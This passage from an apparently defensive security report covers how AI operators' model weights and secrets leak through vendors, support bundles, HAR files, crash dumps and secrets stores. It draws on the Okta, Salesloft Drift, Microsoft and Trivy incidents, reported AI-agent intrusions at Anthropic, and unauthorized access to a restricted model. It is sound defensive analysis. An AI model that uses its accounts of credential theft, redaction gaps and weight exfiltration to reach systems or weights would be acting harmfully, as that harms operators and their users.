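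Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. At first Salesloft indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The investigators then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A customer who relied on Salesloft's first statement would have left some credentials in place for another week.

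Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites, was one of the victims. The thief took the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, and Cloudflare heard about the problem on 23 August, three days after the revocation, according to Salesforce Ben. No employee could have noticed, understood and stopped the export in three minutes. An automatic limit on how much one integration may export could have slowed it.

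Many of the secrets in Cloudflare's support cases belonged to its customers. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send credentials, but they sometimes paste keys or logs into a case while trying to get something fixed. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all, as Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* reports. Cloudflare could search for its own tokens because it knew what they looked like, and it could revoke the ones it found. It couldn't do the same for a customer's password to some other service.

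Much like Cloudflare, an AI operator buys software from vendors and is itself a vendor to the customers who write to its support desk. Those customers have reason to paste in API keys and the prompts that produced a bad answer, which may contain confidential text. The attacker at Cursor, an AI company, found credentials that users had sent to the support desk. Cloudflare accepted responsibility for its vendor, writing that "we are responsible for the choice of tools we use" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Says Support Case Data Compromised by Breach of Salesloft’s Drift*).

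### Business software at Anthropic

In October 2026 the testers mentioned earlier, from a security start-up called Cathedral, broke into Anthropic's business systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days without success, then used AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in third-party software. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that they had accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, along with contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said they hadn't accessed source code or model weights.

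Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) describes the two companies' disagreement about how serious this was. Both have an interest in the answer. Anthropic says its monitoring caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications. Cathedral sells AI security services, so an alarming report helps promote its business. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for *The Washington Post*. He thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better, though he called third-party software a huge problem for any company.

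Cathedral says that it kept its access to a minimum. If so, it may not have tried very hard to get through the barrier between Anthropic's business systems and its weights. A thief who wanted the weights would have kept going after reaching the salaries, so this incident is weak evidence that the barrier works.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the contractor's environment

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organisations so that they could fix their systems first. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day it was announced. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports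 that the group collects information about unreleased models in a private Discord channel. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

A group of unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos model using the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) traces their knowledge of these naming practices to a separate hack of Mercor, a start-up that supplies people to help train AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Mercor's attackers got in through a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM. A weakness in one supplier's software apparently helped unauthorized users find a restricted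 model at another supplier, despite months of security work at Anthropic.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to the model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company had so far detected no breach outside the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems. The contractor's role, the guessed address and the link to Mercor come from Bloomberg's reporting.

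If that reporting is right, guessing the web address was the less worrying part. A web address isn't secret in the way a password is, and a service should refuse anyone who isn't allowed to use the model, even if they know its address. The service apparently authenticated the contractor's account but didn't properly check whether it was authorised to use Mythos. An operator can prevent this by giving a vendor's account an explicit list of permitted models and refusing access to all others, so that a new model stays closed to vendors until somebody adds it.

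The group used the model but isn't reported to have copied its weights. Anthropic could therefore end the group's access, which it couldn't do with a stolen copy. However, the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, two weeks after the announcement. The group had kept to harmless tasks such as building websites, reportedly to avoid attention. Monitoring only for dangerous requests will miss such users, and an operator would do better to check whether each account is being used as its contractor would use it.

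The leak reportedly came through a contractor rather than a partner company, so a shorter list of partners might not have prevented it. CBS News describes Anthropic's vendors as a small number of firms that help develop its models. David Lindner, a security chief quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The formula from the previous section supports his reasoning about numbers, since with 2,000 people and 99.9% confidence in each, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model if a Discord group could get it, but this is a guess, because the group relied on an insider.

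### Asking the customer first

Some cloud providers let customers approve or refuse each request by the provider's staff to access the customer's systems. Suppose the invented operator rents its machines from such a provider. One evening the storage that holds the weights starts to return errors, and the operator opens a support ticket.

The provider's engineer first looks at error counts and other measurements that contain no customer data. If these explain the fault, she repairs it without needing permission. Otherwise, she has to look at the storage itself, so she files an access request with the reason, the ticket number, the storage she wants to open and how long she needs, say four hours.

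A manager at the provider checks the request, which then goes to the approvers the operator has named. If one of them agrees, the engineer gets just-in-time access to only that storage for four hours. If they refuse, or nobody answers in time, she has to work without access. Afterwards, the operator can read a log of who opened what, when, and for which ticket.

How much this protects depends on the scheme's wording. It might cover only staff who deliberately open customer data, so a technician who happens to see some while fixing a crashed machine would need no approval. It might cover people but not the provider's automated programs. It might also cover the stored weight file but not the memory of the serving machines, which holds another complete copy.

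A provider also has good reasons to want exemptions from customer approval. If a fault threatens hundreds of customers overnight, the provider can't wait for each of them to approve access. And if a court orders it to hand over data, it can't let the customer veto the order. After an emergency, the provider can log and explain its access, so the customer can complain if the emergency wasn't real, but a court may forbid the provider from telling the customer anything. For an AI operator, the court-order exemption probably matters more for users' conversations than for model weights, because investigators are more likely to want to know what a suspect typed.

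### What approval can and can't stop

Approval would have done little in the cases above. The BeyondTrust thief had a key that overrode the service's security and might also have overridden an approval step run by the same service. Drift's customers had given their approval once, when they installed the integration, and nobody could practically approve every query a program makes. In the Mythos case, the vendor's worker was authorized to access Anthropic's environment, but not that model.

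Approval requirements guard against a provider's own employee who is curious, bribed or under threat. Such an employee has to invent a reason, get it past a manager and then the customer, and leave a record under their own name. The cases in this section don't show how common that threat is. Against stolen keys and tokens, an operator gets more protection from narrow permissions, short lifetimes, and a rule that a token works only from the vendor's own network addresses than from approval requirements.

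Engineers object that approval slows urgent repairs. If the operator gets ten requests a month during outages and each waits 30 minutes for an answer, its service is down for an extra five hours a month. An on-call approver who answers in two minutes would cut that to 20 minutes. The delay therefore depends mostly on staffing, which is a significant expense for a company of 15 people but a small one for a leading AI company. Impatient staff may start calling ordinary faults emergencies to avoid the wait. An operator can watch for this by counting how many visits used the emergency exemption.

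The other objection, that customers approve requests without checking them, is harder to answer. The approver wants the service back and usually can't tell whether the engineer needs to open the storage. Often the operator called for help because it lacked the expertise to judge this. An approver who agrees to every request adds delay and provides almost no protection beyond the record.

An approver who doesn't understand the provider's repair can still check whether the operator opened the ticket that the request cites, and whether the request concerns the part that is broken. A request to open the weight storage because of a billing problem should fail the second check. Software can make both checks and send only the mismatches to a person, who then has few enough requests to read them properly. Maintenance that the provider starts itself won't match any ticket, but it is rarely urgent,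 so the operator has time to ask questions before approving it.

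## Support bundles and other diagnostic files

An operator that doesn't want a vendor's engineers inside its systems can often send them a file instead, usually a support bundle (or diagnostic bundle). This is an archive of logs, settings and system state used to diagnose faults. The engineers study it on their own computers, so they don't need an account on the operator's systems. But if the file contains a working password, anyone who reads it may be able to get into those systems.

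### Bundles, logs, dumps and recordings

Programs write logs all the time, usually a line or two per event, and the logs normally stay inside the operator's systems. An administrator makes a support bundle after something has gone wrong, to send to someone else. It often contains recent logs along with configuration files, environment variables and a list of what was running.

A memory dump is a copy of what a program or machine had in memory at one moment. Engineers call it a crash dump if a crash triggered it. Memory dumps can contain readable passwords and keys even when the operator encrypts them everywhere else, because a program has to decrypt them before using them.

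A HAR (HTTP Archive) file records the traffic between a browser and a website. Support staff at Okta, which sells login services to companies, routinely ask for these files to reproduce what a customer's browser did (Okta, 2023). The files can include cookies and the session tokens often stored in them, so a thief who gets a file may be able to take over the customer's login.

### From collection to deletion

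Suppose an operator's cluster keeps losing contact with its storage, and the storage vendor asks for a support bundle. One of the operator's administrators runs the collection program. The program needs broad read access because nobody knows yet where the fault is, so it may collect data that most of the company's engineers can't open. The bundle is then stored on a server or the administrator's laptop, where anyone who controls that machine can read it.

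A redaction program should then remove or mask the sensitive values. If the operator leaves this to the vendor, the vendor's upload server receives the secrets before they are redacted.

The administrator uploads the bundle to the vendor's support system. The support agent can read it there, and so can colleagues who take over the case, engineers who help with it, the support system's administrators and any program whose service account has access. If the vendor rents its support system from another company, some of that company's staff may be able to read it too.

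The last step in handling a diagnostic file is to delete it. Gradle's *Docker Hub access credential exposure in Replicated-based installation support bundles* (2022) describes the intended routine at one software company, where customers share bundles with the support team, which then discards them. Other copies can survive in email, bug reports and backups. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, reports that after a break-in at Cloudflare, staff went through the HAR files uploaded to the company's internal wiki and deleted them all in case they contained tokens.

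The access graph has an arrow from each reader to the bundle and from the bundle to every working secret in it. If 200 people at the storage vendor can open the support case, and the bundle contains the key to the weights, the number of people with effective access rises from 92 to 292. A key that works only from inside the operator's network would be much less useful to the vendor's staff. Replacing the key brings the number back down, but deleting the bundle may not, since the operator can't know who made a copy.

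### Why redaction fails

Many redaction programs mask the values of fields whose names are on a list, such as "password" or "token", and miss secrets in fields with other names. Jenkins, a widely used program for building and testing software, seems to have had this problem. According to an advisory archived by Openwall (2022), the redaction feature in its add-on for making support bundles missed some sensitive information, which anyone with the bundle could read. CloudBees (2022), which sells a commercial version of Jenkins, mentions passwords in system variables and in the arguments passed to Java programs.

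OSV's *CVE-2022-25187* (2022), an entry in a database of software flaws, rates the severity of the Jenkins flaw at 6.5 out of 10 and lists every version up to 2.79 as affected. Wiz explains that the fix added a list of keywords whose values the program masks, and that administrators can add their own. Adding keywords helps an operator that knows the names of all its fields, but an update may add a field that the list doesn't cover.

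A secret can also be in a file that the redaction program doesn't clean. Gradle's documentation used to recommend that customers write their credentials for Docker Hub, a public registry of container images, in plain text in a settings file. Gradle's bundles included that file, so customers who followed the instructions exposed their credentials. Gradle later told them to move the credentials and to "consider" revoking the old ones. That advice was rather mild, given that customers may already have sent the old credentials to another company.

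Two later flaws are similar. Tuleap, a tool for managing software projects, left a database password in its troubleshooting archives (CVE-2025-27150). Gerbet (2025) notes in *Redis password is dumped into the generated troubleshooting archives* that support teams who shouldn't have the password were likely to use those archives. Mattermost, a workplace chat program, put credentials from its settings into support packets in plain text (CVE-2026-6346). According to SentinelOne, this flaw became public on 18 May 2026.

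The Tuleap flaw has a severity score of 5.3, while Corgea's *Mattermost doesn't sanitize sensitive configuration fields* gives the Mattermost flaw 8.7. The difference is only a rough guide for an operator, because a general score can't reflect what the leaked password gives access to at a particular company.

Secrets nested inside other objects are harder to find. Red Hat's must-gather tool collects the state of a Kubernetes cluster for support. Kubernetes has a dedicated object type for secrets, which a collection program can recognise and leave out. But Red Hat's software for managing several clusters also has "wrapper" objects that contain copies of credentials, and must-gather collected these without redaction. Lusk (2026) reported the flaw on 18 August in *embedded Secret data in ACM wrapper CRs collected without redaction*, after an AI-assisted code audit found it. Lusk adds that administrators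 routinely upload these archives to support cases.

Red Hat's *Provide tooling to anonymize diagnostic bundles* mentions in passing that tools for anonymising must-gather archives already existed. The entry requests a similar tool for another Red Hat product, on behalf of a customer who needed to clean its data before sharing it with support. Red Hat lists the request as unresolved. It isn't clear whether the existing tools would have caught the nested credentials.

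Free text may have no field names. An error message might quote the whole command that failed, including the password someone typed in it. A program can recognise some keys because they start with a standard prefix, but an ordinary password may look like any other word.

Raw memory is even harder to redact. It has no lines or labels, and a key there may be a few dozen random-looking bytes with several copies in different places. The redaction program has to know where the crashed program stored each copy, but data may not be in its expected place after a crash.

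### The odds of a clean bundle

A redaction program that catches 99% of secrets sounds good. But take a large bundle with 200 secrets in it, and assume that the program catches each one independently with probability 0.99. The chance that it catches all of them is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134,

or about 13%. The other 87% of such bundles would leak at least one secret. For a 99% chance of a clean bundle, the program could afford to miss only about one secret in 20,000.

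In practice, misses are correlated because the same rule handles many secrets. If must-gather misses one credential in a wrapper object, it will probably miss the others in objects of that type. If the 200 secrets were divided into ten kinds of 20, and the rule for each kind had a 99% chance of working for all 20 and otherwise failed for all 20, the probability that all ten rules worked would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

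| | Independent misses | Misses by kind |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean bundle | 13% | 90% |
| Average number of secrets leaked per bundle | 2 | 2 |
| Average number leaked when a bundle isn't clean | 2.3 | 21 |

So the 13% figure is probably too pessimistic for a single bundle. However, a faulty rule will fail again in next month's bundle and in the bundles of every other customer with the same version. Running the same program again won't help, but a scanner that works differently might.

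Even a well-redacted bundle needs a limit on who can open it. On 12 August 2026, JFrog announced that a flaw in Artifactory, its artifact registry, might let a user with few rights read restricted support information under conditions it didn't specify (CVE-2026-68758). It classed the flaw as missing authorisation. JFrog had already fixed its hosted service, but customers who ran Artifactory themselves had to install an update. Better redaction would have made the information less useful to such a user but wouldn't have fixed the missing authorisation.

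### The Okta breach

Okta runs the login system for thousands of companies, so a stolen administrator session there can give an intruder access to much of a customer's other software. From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to the separate system where customers file support cases. Okta's chief security officer reports in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) that the intruder reached files associated with 134 customers, less than 1% of the total, and used session tokens from HAR files to hijack sessions at five of them.

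The intruder used a service account that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that profile. Okta thinks the intruder most likely got them by breaking into the employee's Google account or a personal device. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) explains that a service account can't use the second login check that protects human users, because no person is there to complete it. The journalist Dan Goodin pointed out that Okta could still have limited which network addresses the account could log in from.

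On 2 October an Okta support agent asked an administrator at BeyondTrust, the remote-support company from the previous section, for a HAR file. Within 30 minutes of the administrator uploading the file, an attacker was using the session cookie it contained, according to BeyondTrust (2023). The administrator's strong login method didn't prevent this because the cookie came from a session that had already passed the login check. BeyondTrust's rules required a company-managed device for the main administration page, which kept the attacker out. The attacker then switched to Okta's API, where those rules didn't apply, and created an account with a name like those of existing service accounts. BeyondTrust noticed and disabled the account before the attacker could use it.

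BeyondTrust warned Okta the same day. The password-manager company 1Password had already reported suspicious activity on 29 September, and Okta had suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 1Password received assurances that Okta had not been breached, and shifted its investigation to its employee who had uploaded the file.

Okta missed the intruder's downloads for 14 days because its investigators were looking at the wrong log entries. The support system records one type of event when a user opens a file through a support case and another when a user goes directly to a page that lists files, as the intruder did. BeyondTrust asked for the logs and got an incomplete set. Its technology chief told TechTarget that some of BeyondTrust's own requests were missing. On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta a suspicious IP address. Okta searched for it, identified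 the service account on 16 October and disabled the account the next day.

The stolen tokens kept working after Okta disabled the account. Okta revoked the ones it knew about on 17 October, but its logs were missing the intruder's final hours. On 18 October an attacker used a token from a Cloudflare employee's support ticket to get into Cloudflare's Okta system. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) say in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that Cloudflare detected the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta told it about the breach. Okta found the downloads missing from its logs on 19 October and revoked those tokens too.

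Okta later corrected its account of what the intruder took. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident*, published on 29 November, says that the intruder had also downloaded a report with the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system. Okta had recreated this report with a filter on during its first investigation, and later noticed that the intruder's file was larger than its own copy. For 99.6% of these people, the only contact information was a name and an email address. Those details are still useful for phishing, because many of the people were administrators, and 6% of Okta's customers didn't require multi-factor authentication for their administrators. An outside forensic firm found no further malicious activity, and Okta said that it was changing how long the support system keeps data.

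Cloudflare meant to replace all of the thousands of credentials leaked in the Okta breach, but missed one token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed they were unused. Prince and colleagues report that an attacker started trying these on 14 November and got into Cloudflare's wiki, bug database and source code. Cloudflare assumes that the attacker took 76 code repositories. It noticed the attacker on 23 November and then replaced more than 5,000 credentials. It found no evidence that the attacker had reached customer databases or AI models.

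BeyondTrust and Cloudflare both sell security products and both credit their own tools with stopping the attack, so some scepticism about the details is reasonable. But it seems clear that the customers found the breach through their own monitoring, since Okta identified the intruder only with BeyondTrust's help. An AI operator with weaker monitoring might have learned about a stolen session only when Okta told it.

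### Microsoft's crash-dump theory

In May and June 2023, hackers associated with the Chinese government broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts. The hackers had a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge valid login tokens and open mailboxes without passwords. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its token checks meant the forged tokens also worked for business and government email.

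On 6 September, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) offered an explanation for the theft of the key. In April 2021 the system that signed consumer tokens crashed and produced a crash dump. A timing fault prevented Microsoft's software from removing the key from the dump. Staff moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network, where a scan for credentials missed the key. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft no longer had logs that would show the theft, but called this the most probable way the hackers had got the key.

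That version of events is still easy to find, but Microsoft has withdrawn an important part of it. In November 2023, the company told the Board it had realised soon after publication that the account was inaccurate, because it had found no crash dump containing the key. It didn't correct the public version until 12 March 2024, six months after publication and after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans. Microsoft also said in the correction that the timing fault had affected whether the dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key could be in it.

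The Board cited the late correction as one of its reasons for concluding that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key when it was created and a quantum computer that could break the encryption, but the Board concluded that the company still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

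Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that the key left the secure environment by mistake and that the hackers found it through an engineer's account. This is partly plausible, because the same group got into Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account in 2021, and Microsoft believes the group reached sensitive identity data there. But Microsoft gave the Board no specific evidence linking that intrusion to the 2023 one. The case therefore shouldn't count as a known theft from a crash dump. It is better evidence that a company can lose an extremely valuable key and not be able to work out how, partly because it no longer has the logs.

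Microsoft originally wrote that moving the dump was consistent with its standard debugging process, and later explained that it had meant only that nothing prohibited the move at the time. The company now bans staff from taking such material out of the production environment. The ban makes sense whether or not the theory is true, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a dump contains a key.

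### Prompts and model weights in diagnostic files

Diagnostic files pose extra problems for AI operators because a fault in a hosted model may depend on exactly what a user typed. One prompt might crash the serving program or produce a bizarre answer when thousands of others work normally, so the engineer has a good reason to ask for it. A trace, which records the steps the system took to handle a request, may already contain the user's prompt, the system prompt and the answer.

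Prompts are free text, so a redaction program has few field names to identify what to remove. The coding session records stolen from Cursor, for example, contained unredacted credentials. A program may detect an API key in a prompt, but it can't reliably determine whether a paragraph about a merger is public news or a secret. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by writing a harmless prompt that causes the same fault. If the fault depends only on a prompt's length, they can use meaningless text of that length.

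A dump of an accelerator's memory could expose more, including part of the model and users' conversations. Accelerators are the graphics processors or similar chips that run a model, and their memory holds the model's weights and intermediate results for each conversation in progress. Someone who has the weights may be able to recover much of the text from those results. This risk follows from how the machines work, but none of the incidents above involved such a dump.

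A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. If the operator spreads it evenly over eight accelerators, each holds 17.5 gigabytes of weights. A memory dump from one accelerator would contain an eighth of the model, which is of little use on its own. But if the operator's software dumps the memory of all eight after a crash, the files together could contain every weight. A thief would still have to work out how the pieces fit together, but an employee who knows the serving software could probably do that.

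Such a dump could also disguise the large transfer needed to steal the weights. A 140-gigabyte upload to a hardware vendor's support system might look normal, especially after a real crash, and a malicious administrator could cause a crash deliberately. An operator can leave accelerator memory out of dumps unless a second person approves its inclusion, and can apply its limits on outgoing data to support uploads. If the vendor's engineers need a full dump, they can examine it on a machine inside the production environment.

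### Comparing the remedies

The most dependable way to keep a secret out of a support bundle is not to collect it. A collection program can include only the fields on an approved list. When an update adds a new field, the program leaves it out until someone decides it's safe, whereas a program with a list of forbidden words would include it by default. However, the vendor's engineer may then lack the setting that explains the fault and have to ask for it, perhaps while the service is down. Free-text fields also need care, since allowing a field called "error message" allows whatever is in the message.

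The operator should redact secrets from the remaining fields before uploading the bundle. The operator can also search the bundle for the exact value of every secret in its own secrets store, which Jenkins-style keyword lists don't do. This search would catch a password under an unexpected name, inside another object or in the middle of an error message. It needs to cover common encodings too, because some systems, such as Kubernetes, normally present secrets in encoded form. It can't find passwords that users have pasted into prompts, because the operator doesn't have a list of them. The search program also has to read every secret, which makes it a sensitive target.

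In customer review, someone at the operator looks through the bundle before sending it. This may work well for a short settings file, but with an archive of several thousand files, the reviewer is likely to approve it without checking it properly. The reviewer's time is better spent checking a list of the bundle's contents, especially anything that wasn't in the previous bundle.

Short retention reduces how many bundles an intruder can read. If a vendor receives ten bundles a day and keeps them for a year, an intruder with 19 days of access, as at Okta, could read the 3,650 already stored and the 190 that arrive during the intrusion, or 3,840 in total. If the vendor keeps them for 14 days, the total is 330. Short retention does not protect a customer whose file is stolen soon after upload, as at BeyondTrust, where the attacker needed less than half an hour.

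The remaining option is to replace whatever was exposed. For a HAR file, this can be as simple as logging out before sending it, provided the website then cancels the session. Replacing keys and passwords takes more work, but it protects the operator even if the operator doesn't know who has copies. The operator has to replace all of them, including those it thinks nobody uses, as Cloudflare found out. It can't replace a user's conversation or a model's weights, so those need to stay out of the bundle.

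## Secrets stores and the keys they hold

An operator replacing an exposed key has to know which programs use it, but keys tend to get copied. An engineer pastes one into a script, a colleague copies the script, and a year later nobody knows how many copies exist. A secrets store, also called a vault, keeps the original in one place, and each program has to request it.

### How a store works

The invented operator's serving program needs a key to open the storage that holds the model weights. An administrator puts this key in the secrets store, which encrypts it with a data key before writing it to disk. The store then encrypts the data key with a master key that it doesn't keep on the same disk. A thief who copies only the disk, or an old backup of it, can't read the secrets. When the master key changes, the store has to re-encrypt only the data key, not thousands of secrets.

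The store needs the master key when it starts. Some operators keep the key in special hardware or with their cloud provider. Others split it among several administrators, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each administrator gets one point on the line. A single point is useless because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height, but any two points determine the line and therefore the key. To require three administrators, the operator uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a curve of degree k − 1 takes k points.

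Splitting the key protects a secrets store only while the store is switched off. A running store keeps its keys in memory, so an intruder who controls the server can decrypt everything in the store.

A policy determines which identities may read which secrets. The operator's policy might let the serving program's service account read only the storage key. When the program requests the key, the store checks the program's identity, looks up the policy, records the request in the audit log and returns the key.

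The program still receives a long-lived key that a thief could copy. Some stores can avoid this by creating credentials on request. HashiCorp Vault, one of the most widely used stores, does this and makes the credentials expire automatically, as the security company Cyata explains. The store has the storage system create a credential for this program alone, with a lease that sets how long it will work. The program can usually renew the lease, up to a maximum. If the credential leaks, the operator can see from the log which program received it and revoke it without interrupting any other program.

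Some systems can't issue credentials on request. An old database may have a single password, and an outside company may give out API keys by hand. The operator can then only replace the secret on a schedule. This is called rotation, and it helps only if the old value stops working.

### Other places where secrets end up

A key-management service holds encryption keys and uses them to encrypt or decrypt data that other programs send it. The keys normally don't leave the service, so an intruder in one of those programs can get data decrypted while they have access but can't copy the key. A database password can't be protected this way, because the program has to send the password to the database. A secrets store therefore has to give its secrets to the programs that use them. Many stores rely on a key-management service to protect their master key.

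A Kubernetes Secret is an object stored in the cluster's database. By default, Kubernetes encodes it but doesn't encrypt it, and anyone can reverse the encoding. An administrator can turn on encryption, but users allowed to create workloads in the same namespace can still read the Secret.

An environment variable is mainly a way to deliver a secret to a program. All the program's code can read the value, programs it launches usually inherit it, and support bundles often include it. If the secrets store rotates the secret, the program keeps the old value until it restarts.

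| | Does the program receive the secret? | Can the secret expire on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets store | Yes | Yes, if the store created it on request |
| Key-management service | No, the service uses the key itself | Not usually |
| Kubernetes Secret | Yes | Not usually |
| Environment variable | Yes, for as long as it runs | Only if whoever issued it set a limit |

Hugging Face had trouble in 2024 with secrets stored in Spaces, its service for hosting small AI apps. Users can save tokens and API keys there, and their apps receive them as environment variables (Security Boulevard, 2024). This is better than writing keys into source code, but a flaw that lets outsiders read files on the machine may also expose the variables. Researchers had reported two such flaws in Gradio, a popular tool for building these apps.

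Hugging Face announced in its *Space secrets leak disclosure* that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that someone had read some of the secrets. It did not say how many were affected or what the cause was. It revoked Hugging Face tokens among those secrets and emailed their owners, but users had to replace keys from other companies themselves.

The company also added a key-management service for Spaces secrets and removed organisation-wide tokens, which made it easier to trace who had done what. Encrypting the stored secrets protects them from someone who copies the database, but it does little against a flaw in the app itself, because the app has already decrypted them.

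### The first secret

A program has to prove its identity before a store will give it anything. If the proof is a password, the operator has to keep that password somewhere outside the store. An operator that moves 500 secrets into a store but leaves the store's password in a settings file hasn't gained much, because anyone who reads the file can get every secret that the program may read.

Operators usually solve this by having the platform confirm the program's identity, so nobody has to install a password. A cloud provider knows the identity of each machine because it started them all, and it can give each one a signed statement of identity that expires soon. The program passes the statement to the store, which checks the signature and applies the right policy. Kubernetes can do the same for a container by giving it a token for its service account.

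The store then depends on the code that checks these statements, and this code has failed before. Wilhelm (2020), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, found two flaws in how Vault handled identities from Amazon's and Google's clouds, which let an attacker get past the identity check in the affected configurations. HashiCorp fixed both in August 2020. *Exploiting a full chain of trust flaws* (Porat, 2025) describes a similar problem in Conjur, CyberArk's secrets store. An attacker with no credentials could get past its check of Amazon identities and eventually run programs on the store's server.

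Even a perfect check of a program's identity can't show whether the right person started it. If one of the invented operator's 25 cluster administrators started a program under the account that reads the weights, the cluster would correctly confirm the program's account, and the store would give it the storage key. Installing a secrets store therefore doesn't by itself lower the number of people with effective access to the weights below 92.

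### How long a stolen secret works

Suppose a thief copies all of an operator's secrets at a random moment and then loses access. The operator replaces each secret every L days, with the replacement dates spread evenly. After t days, the share of stolen secrets that still work is

1 − t/L,

until t reaches L, when none of them do. If L is 90 days, the share after one day is 89/90, or about 99%. Credentials that last an hour will all have expired by then.

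| Time since the theft | Replaced every 90 days | Replaced every 7 days | Expire after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 99.98% | 99.7% | 50% |
| 1 day | 98.9% | 85.7% | 0% |
| 30 days | 66.7% | 0% | 0% |

After it is stolen, a secret keeps working for half its lifetime on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day secret and 30 minutes for a one-hour credential. Rotating secrets quarterly instead of yearly would do little to stop a thief who uses them the same night.

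Many organisations don't rotate their secrets even once a year. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, retested valid secrets that it had first found in 2022 and reports that 64% still worked in January 2026. None would have worked if their owners had rotated them every 90 days. Exposed secrets may belong to careless owners, so the percentage is probably lower for secrets in a well-run store.

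The calculation assumes that the thief has left. If he still controls the serving program, he can request a new credential every hour, as the program does, so he has working credentials for as long as he stays and up to an hour afterwards. Agents read 956 secrets at OpenAI during the July 2026 intrusions, which a later section describes. An hour may also be enough for someone who only wants to copy data, since the thief who took Cloudflare's support cases needed just over three minutes.

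Replacing secrets during an attack is harder than replacing them on schedule. In a scheduled replacement, the operator often lets the old and new values both work for a while so that no program breaks. During an attack, this overlap can let the intruder use an old credential to read the new ones.

Something like this may have happened to Trivy, an open-source scanner for security flaws in software. According to a timeline from Aqua Security (2026), Trivy's developer, attackers took a privileged token in late February 2026. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and the attackers kept their access. OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* adds that the team didn't revoke all the old credentials at once, so an intruder with a working token could have taken the replacements. On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy.

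A safer order is to revoke every old credential, remove the intruder, and only then create new credentials. The service may be down in the meantime, so people are tempted to create the new ones first.

### One central store, or several

The case for a central store is that an operator can't control secrets, rotate them or log their use if it doesn't know where they are. Without a central store, each team keeps its own keys, and some of those keys become public.

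For its November 2025 *Exposure Report*, Wiz searched for secrets leaked by companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, excluding the few with no presence on GitHub. It found at least one verified leak at 65% of the rest, or roughly 30 companies. One of these had no public code repositories and only 14 members in its GitHub organisation.

Wiz's researchers searched much more thoroughly than an ordinary scanner would, checking old versions of files, deleted copies of projects, the logs of automated jobs, and the personal repositories of people who seemed to work for each company. They also looked for types of AI key that other scanners often miss. In a deleted copy of one company's project, they found a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models. The company didn't allow Wiz to name it.

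That token is an example of how a single secret can lead to model weights without anyone breaking into a serving machine. The 65% figure calls for caution because it counts a company that leaked one minor key the same as the company that exposed 1,000 models, and because Wiz sells security products. On the other hand, the survey covered only GitHub and related public material, so it would have missed secrets that leaked elsewhere.

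Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies either didn't arrive or got no reply. A central store would have helped only the companies that acted on the warning, since somebody has to revoke the key.

The main objection to a central store is that whoever breaks into it gets everything. In August 2025 Cyata published 14 flaws in two leading stores, nine in Vault and five in Conjur. The worst let an attacker take over the store completely, in Conjur's case without any credentials. An attacker needed administrator-level access to do this in Vault, but some of the other flaws made that access easier to get, for instance by weakening the limit on password guesses.

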